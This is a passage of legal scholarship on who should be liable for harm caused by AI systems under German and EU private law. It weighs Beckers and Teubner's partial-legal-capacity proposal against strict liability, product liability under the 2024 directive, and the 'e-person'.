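This retreat strengthens Auer's argument that liability doesn't require a new status. She points out that product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and that nobody acquires legal capacity merely by being liable. Beckers and Teubner now attribute wrongful acts to a risk pool that is not a person, and a fund pays for them. The legislature could likewise avoid creating a new status for sales programs by adding a sentence to § 278 that makes a debtor liable for a program's errors as for an assistant's fault. Mrs Brandt would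 then get her €40,000.

In the 2024 edition, Beckers and Teubner argue that private law must choose between giving AI systems a legal status and accepting more accidents for which nobody is liable. The extra sentence in § 278 would avoid both. They could reply that judges can recognise partial capacity without waiting for the legislature, but a court willing to create a new legal subject could also take the smaller step of extending § 278 by analogy.

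Their better argument is that a program should have the same legal status when it makes a contract, when it performs the contract and in tort. Partial capacity would cover all three. In performance and tort, however, the capacity to breach a duty adds little to a rule that the program's errors count as the operator's. The status matters more when contracts are made, because the law of representation requires someone other than the firm to make the declaration, but Auer's charge of circularity is also hardest to answer there.

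## Rival remedies and the response in European law

Most lawyers who see a liability gap want to close it without giving software a legal status. Some would impose more duties on the people who make and use it, while others would make the operator or the manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. Another group would go further than Teubner and make software an e-person, a full legal person that pays for harm out of its own assets. Beckers and Teubner reject all these remedies.

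### More duties of care

The European Commission has tried to widen the duties of manufacturers and operators, leaving national courts to award damages for breaches. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. If a firm breaches one of these duties and someone suffers harm, a court can consider the breach when deciding whether the firm was at fault. Beckers and Teubner find this approach elegant at first sight, because it works with each country's existing law and lets legislators reclassify systems as the technology changes. But it is open to the same objection as Auer's stricter duties, since some harm remains even when everyone complies.

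Defenders of fault liability can answer that in many cases someone did break a duty, but the victim cannot prove it. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach had influenced what the system did. A patient who suspected that a hospital had skipped the required checks on a diagnostic program would have had a better chance of winning. The directive would have been no use to Mrs Brandt, because the sales firm can disclose its records and they are in order. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, so the EU will not provide even this limited help for now.

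### Strict liability

Beckers and Teubner concede that strict liability is the generally preferred solution. In their 2023 article, they count the Vienna private-law scholar Christiane Wendehorst among its supporters.

They object that strict liability was designed for causal risks, in which a physical process goes wrong, as when a boiler bursts. A sales program that holds apples back too long has made a bad decision. They call this a decision risk and want liability for it only if the decision was unlawful. Under strict liability, they argue, the operator pays even for lawful behaviour. At the same time, strict liability usually covers only injury and damage to property.

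Suppose a delivery robot brakes hard to avoid a child, and a cyclist behind it falls and breaks her wrist. Any careful courier would have braked too. Under a strict liability rule the operator must compensate her, but under Teubner's rule he doesn't have to, because the robot decided correctly.

The cyclist seems to have little reason to care whether the robot's decision was wrongful. If a driverless taxi had braked in the same way, its keeper would normally be liable under the existing German rules for cars, however sensible the manoeuvre was. The incentive argument also supports strict liability here, because an operator who pays only for wrongful decisions has no reason to count the cost of other accidents when deciding whether to send out 50 robots or 500.

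For financial loss, Beckers and Teubner have the better case. Markets cause lawful losses all the time. If a rival grower's program undercuts Mrs Brandt by two cents a kilogram, she loses money, but nobody thinks the rival should compensate her. A rule that made operators pay for every financial loss their software caused would be unworkable, so a court has to ask whether the software's decision was wrongful. Legislators could still include some financial losses in such a rule. The European Parliament's 2020 draft on operator liability would have covered serious non-material harm if it led to a provable economic loss.

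A legislature could also confine strict liability to particular technologies. The Italian lawyer Andrea Bertolini favours separate rules for different classes of application, such as drones and driverless cars. Beckers and Teubner expect this to produce an endless series of special rules that always lag behind the technology. ChatGPT appeared while the EU institutions were still working on the AI Act, and they argue that the Act's definition of an AI system did not fit ChatGPT properly. They also fear that politicians would protect the victims of whatever was in the news, so that people hit by driverless cars would get strict liability while hospital patients got nothing.

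That is a fair worry, though German strict liability has grown in much the same way, with separate rules for railways, cars and aircraft. These rules are untidy, but many accident victims have received compensation under them.

### Product liability

Supporters of wider manufacturer liability argue that the manufacturer creates the risk, can influence it and earns money from it. Gerhard Wagner, whom Beckers and Teubner quote, has made a similar argument. As a system decides more for itself, its user controls less and its safety depends more on its designer.

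Beckers and Teubner reply that people mistake product liability for strict liability when it is closer to fault liability, since a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it met all its duties. The EU legislature describes it as liability without fault, and for some defects that is accurate. If one lemonade bottle in a million leaves the factory with a hairline crack and explodes, the manufacturer pays even if its quality control was excellent.

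Copies of a program are normally identical, so nearly all software defects are defects of design. In design cases, courts tend to ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to the question they ask in a negligence case. The objection is therefore stronger for software than for lemonade, although a court can still find a design defective without deciding which engineer was careless.

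Beckers and Teubner also object that product liability contradicts itself. It classes an algorithm as a flawed object, yet courts would measure the algorithm's behaviour against standards of care, sometimes higher ones than they apply to people. Beckers and Teubner think liability for conduct would be more honest. But engineers and judges routinely assess objects by their behaviour. If a car needs 60 metres to stop where comparable cars need 40, its brakes are defective, and nobody has to treat the brakes as an actor to say so. A driving program that fails to detect pedestrians at dusk can be defective in the same way. The objection is therefore weak unless one already accepts that the program makes decisions in Teubner's sense.

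### The electronic person

The German lawyer Susanne Beck has worked out how an e-person might function. Each machine would be entered in a public register, like a company, and receive a number. Manufacturers and users would pay in capital before the machine went into public use. The amount would depend on the machine's field of use, its dangers and its degree of autonomy. Anyone dealing with the machine could look up how much money backed it. Other writers would rely on compulsory insurance or let the software earn its own money.

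Beckers and Teubner's main objection to giving software its own assets is that this mistakes the software's role. Today's programs serve the interests of the people and firms that use them, so they need no property of their own. Money set aside for them would be dead capital. If liability were limited to that capital, manufacturers and users would be better off than before. Suppose a care robot backed by €100,000 injures a patient, causing losses of €400,000. The patient would be left €300,000 short, while the manufacturer and the care home would owe nothing more.

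A defender could answer that the law tolerates the same problem in limited companies. Legislators could also set the capital higher or keep the humans liable for the rest. If the humans stayed liable, though, the patient would rely on them for most of her money, and the e-person would be little more than a labelled bank account. The complaint about dead capital is less convincing from Beckers and Teubner, since their own industry fund for trading algorithms would also hold money in reserve, although a shared fund would need less of it than thousands of separate ones.

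They rule out full legal personality for now, but think the law would have to consider it if programs began to trade for their own profit, as "digital entrepreneurs". They cite 2021 research that found only two extreme cases of organisations run by autonomous algorithms, Plantoid and Metronome, both of which still needed some human action.

### What European institutions did

The idea of an e-person became famous in February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics. The Parliament asked the Commission to examine several options, though Beckers and Teubner present the resolution as a call for legislation. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots electronic persons, responsible for making good the damage they cause. Experts in robotics, law and ethics protested in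 an open letter that electronic personhood rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do.

The Commission then asked a group of experts, including Wendehorst, to examine liability for new technologies. In 2019 the group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they cause to existing persons. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could cause significant harm in public spaces. For other cases it proposed a rule close to Teubner's for performance assistants, under which anyone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper would be liable as they would be for the helper. Courts would judge the system by human standards until such systems outperform people, and after that by comparable technology.

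The group's approach is awkward for Teubner because it reaches much the same result as his in the case of the sales firm, including something like his "reasonable algorithm", without giving the program any capacity. The group's combination of rules also weakens the complaint that the rival camps offer one solution for every situation.

In October 2020 the Parliament dropped the e-person and called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The German Jurists' Conference, a large congress that votes on proposals for law reform, rejected the e-person unanimously in 2022. Teubner also rejects the e-person, so neither decision counts directly against him. But they do show that lawmakers who abandoned it looked for a human or company to hold liable, rather than adopting partial capacity as a middle course.

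### Testing the gap against the new directive

The EU did change product liability with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states, including Germany, have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cut-off by a day, so the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to products sold earlier, so they will matter for years.

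Software is now clearly a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Neither information alone nor a service alone is a product, but a digital service can count as part of a product that needs it to perform one of its functions. A manufacturer that can still send updates keeps the product within its control after the sale.

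Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it only for work. They can also claim for lost data. If a faulty storage program wipes a family's photographs and a specialist charges €1,500 to recover them, the family can claim that cost, but a shop that loses its accounts in the same way cannot. The directive does not cover financial loss on its own, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

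Manufacturers still have several defences. They can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence in some circumstances. If software stays within the manufacturer's control after sale, the test covers the whole period of control. A manufacturer cannot escape liability just by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if its own update caused the defect. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

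So a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has a much better claim than Beckers and Teubner's account of product liability suggests. She does not have to identify a careless programmer, and the robot's unpredictability does not automatically excuse its manufacturer. She still has to prove a defect or persuade the court to presume one, and a robot that is safer than any human courier may injure someone without being defective. The liability gap for physical injury is therefore much narrower, but some of it remains.

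The directive changes almost nothing for Samathur Li, who sued over the losses from K1's trading. Even if K1 counted as a defective product and European law applied, the directive would not cover his loss, because it was purely financial. Mrs Brandt also lost only money. Nor does the directive cover a company that a newspaper's software wrongly links to tax evasion, or most victims of a flash crash.

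The directive leaves contract law and other rules untouched, so these people can still bring claims under them. Teubner's proposal would make a difference to those claims. The directive prevents Germany from making manufacturers' liability for defective products stricter than the common European standard, but it allows a rule about operators and their contracts, such as an extension of § 278.

### Followers and revisers

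Some scholars have adopted all or part of Teubner's idea. Müller comes closest to him on contracts in *Der Einsatz Digitaler Agenten im Rechtsverkehr* (2023), a doctoral thesis at Humboldt University in Berlin. Müller accepts that a software agent can have legal capacity as its user's representative and thinks courts can recognize this capacity by analogy, without a new statute. He leaves liability for harm aside.

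Part of Müller's argument is economic. A human representative may pursue his own interests at his employer's expense, for example by selling cheaply to a friend. A program has no interests of its own, so Müller sees it as a technical solution to this problem and thinks private law should be open to it. He compares a program's capacity to a minor's. In German law, a sixteen-year-old can represent someone else even though he can make only limited contracts for himself, because the consequences fall on the person he represents.

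Müller also considers who should compensate a buyer when the program exceeds its authority, which Teubner's summary left open. If the apple program sells below its minimum price and has no assets or insurance, he thinks it would be an abuse for the firm simply to disown the sale. But he would make the firm cover only the buyer's reliance loss. A buyer who had spent €500 on a lorry would recover that sum, but not the profit he hoped to make on cheap apples. This is a sensible compromise, although it makes the firm pay for a sale it did not authorise.

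Müller also writes, less helpfully for Teubner, that people who deal with automated systems on the internet assume that a business, and ultimately a human being, is using the systems as aids. If he is right, this assumption supports the tool doctrine at least as well as it supports treating the program as an actor. Müller's own case does not depend on it, since he relies mainly on the purpose of the law of representation.

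Linardatos (2021) changes the proposal more in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*. He opens with a parable from 1908 in which five philosophers wake after a hundred years, see an electric tram and argue about what kind of horse is pulling it. One suggests an imaginary horse, another the tram company. A passing schoolboy tells them that force moves a carriage, and that a horse is only one source of it.

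Linardatos leaves out much of Teubner's framework when a program works for a single user. He uses the law of representation as a model for contracts but attributes the program's declarations to the user on the basis of risk. He applies § 278 by analogy to machines that help perform a contract, and he does not think a court needs a digital substitute for human fault. He also thinks the rule does not depend on the helper being able to respond to incentives, which answers one of Auer's objections. Outside contract, he proposes strict liability for users where no special rule applies.

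Linardatos finds more use for a legal person where many people and systems contribute to a risk and victims cannot tell whom to sue. He would allow a registered e-person in such cases, with a liability fund financed through insurance or capital, and he drafts a statute for it. Victims would have a single party to claim against, and the contributors would avoid costly disputes among themselves. He insists that the e-person must not shield individual firms. This almost reverses Teubner's scheme, which gives legal capacity to the single agent and gives the network a fund without legal personality. Linardatos's version has some appeal, because a legal person is most useful when it gathers scattered claims and money in one place, and a sales firm with one program is already easy to find.

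Linardatos also goes back to Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the nineteenth-century jurist whom lawyers often cite for the view that only human beings naturally have legal capacity. But Savigny accepted that the state could confer legal personality on associations. Linardatos concludes that even on Savigny's view a machine could have a legal status if the state granted it. This requirement leaves less room for Beckers and Teubner's hope that judges could recognise partial legal capacity on their own, as they did for the civil-law partnership.

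Others, including Auer, remain unconvinced. In *Rechtsfähigkeit von KI*, part of an Austrian handbook, Hanzl and Reinisch discuss partial capacity as a possible compromise but conclude that today's AI has no legal personality under current law.

The proposal has influenced scholars more than lawmakers. None of the European measures described above adopts it, and Beckers and Teubner complain of the persistent refusal in German legal doctrine to apply the law of representation to algorithms. Courts have dealt with some automated statements without relying on partial legal capacity. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel ruled against a business-information service that had wrongly reported a company was to be struck off for lack of assets, after software matched an official notice to the wrong company. The court held the service directly responsible because it had chosen to publish such reports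 automatically, and the software's legal status did not matter.
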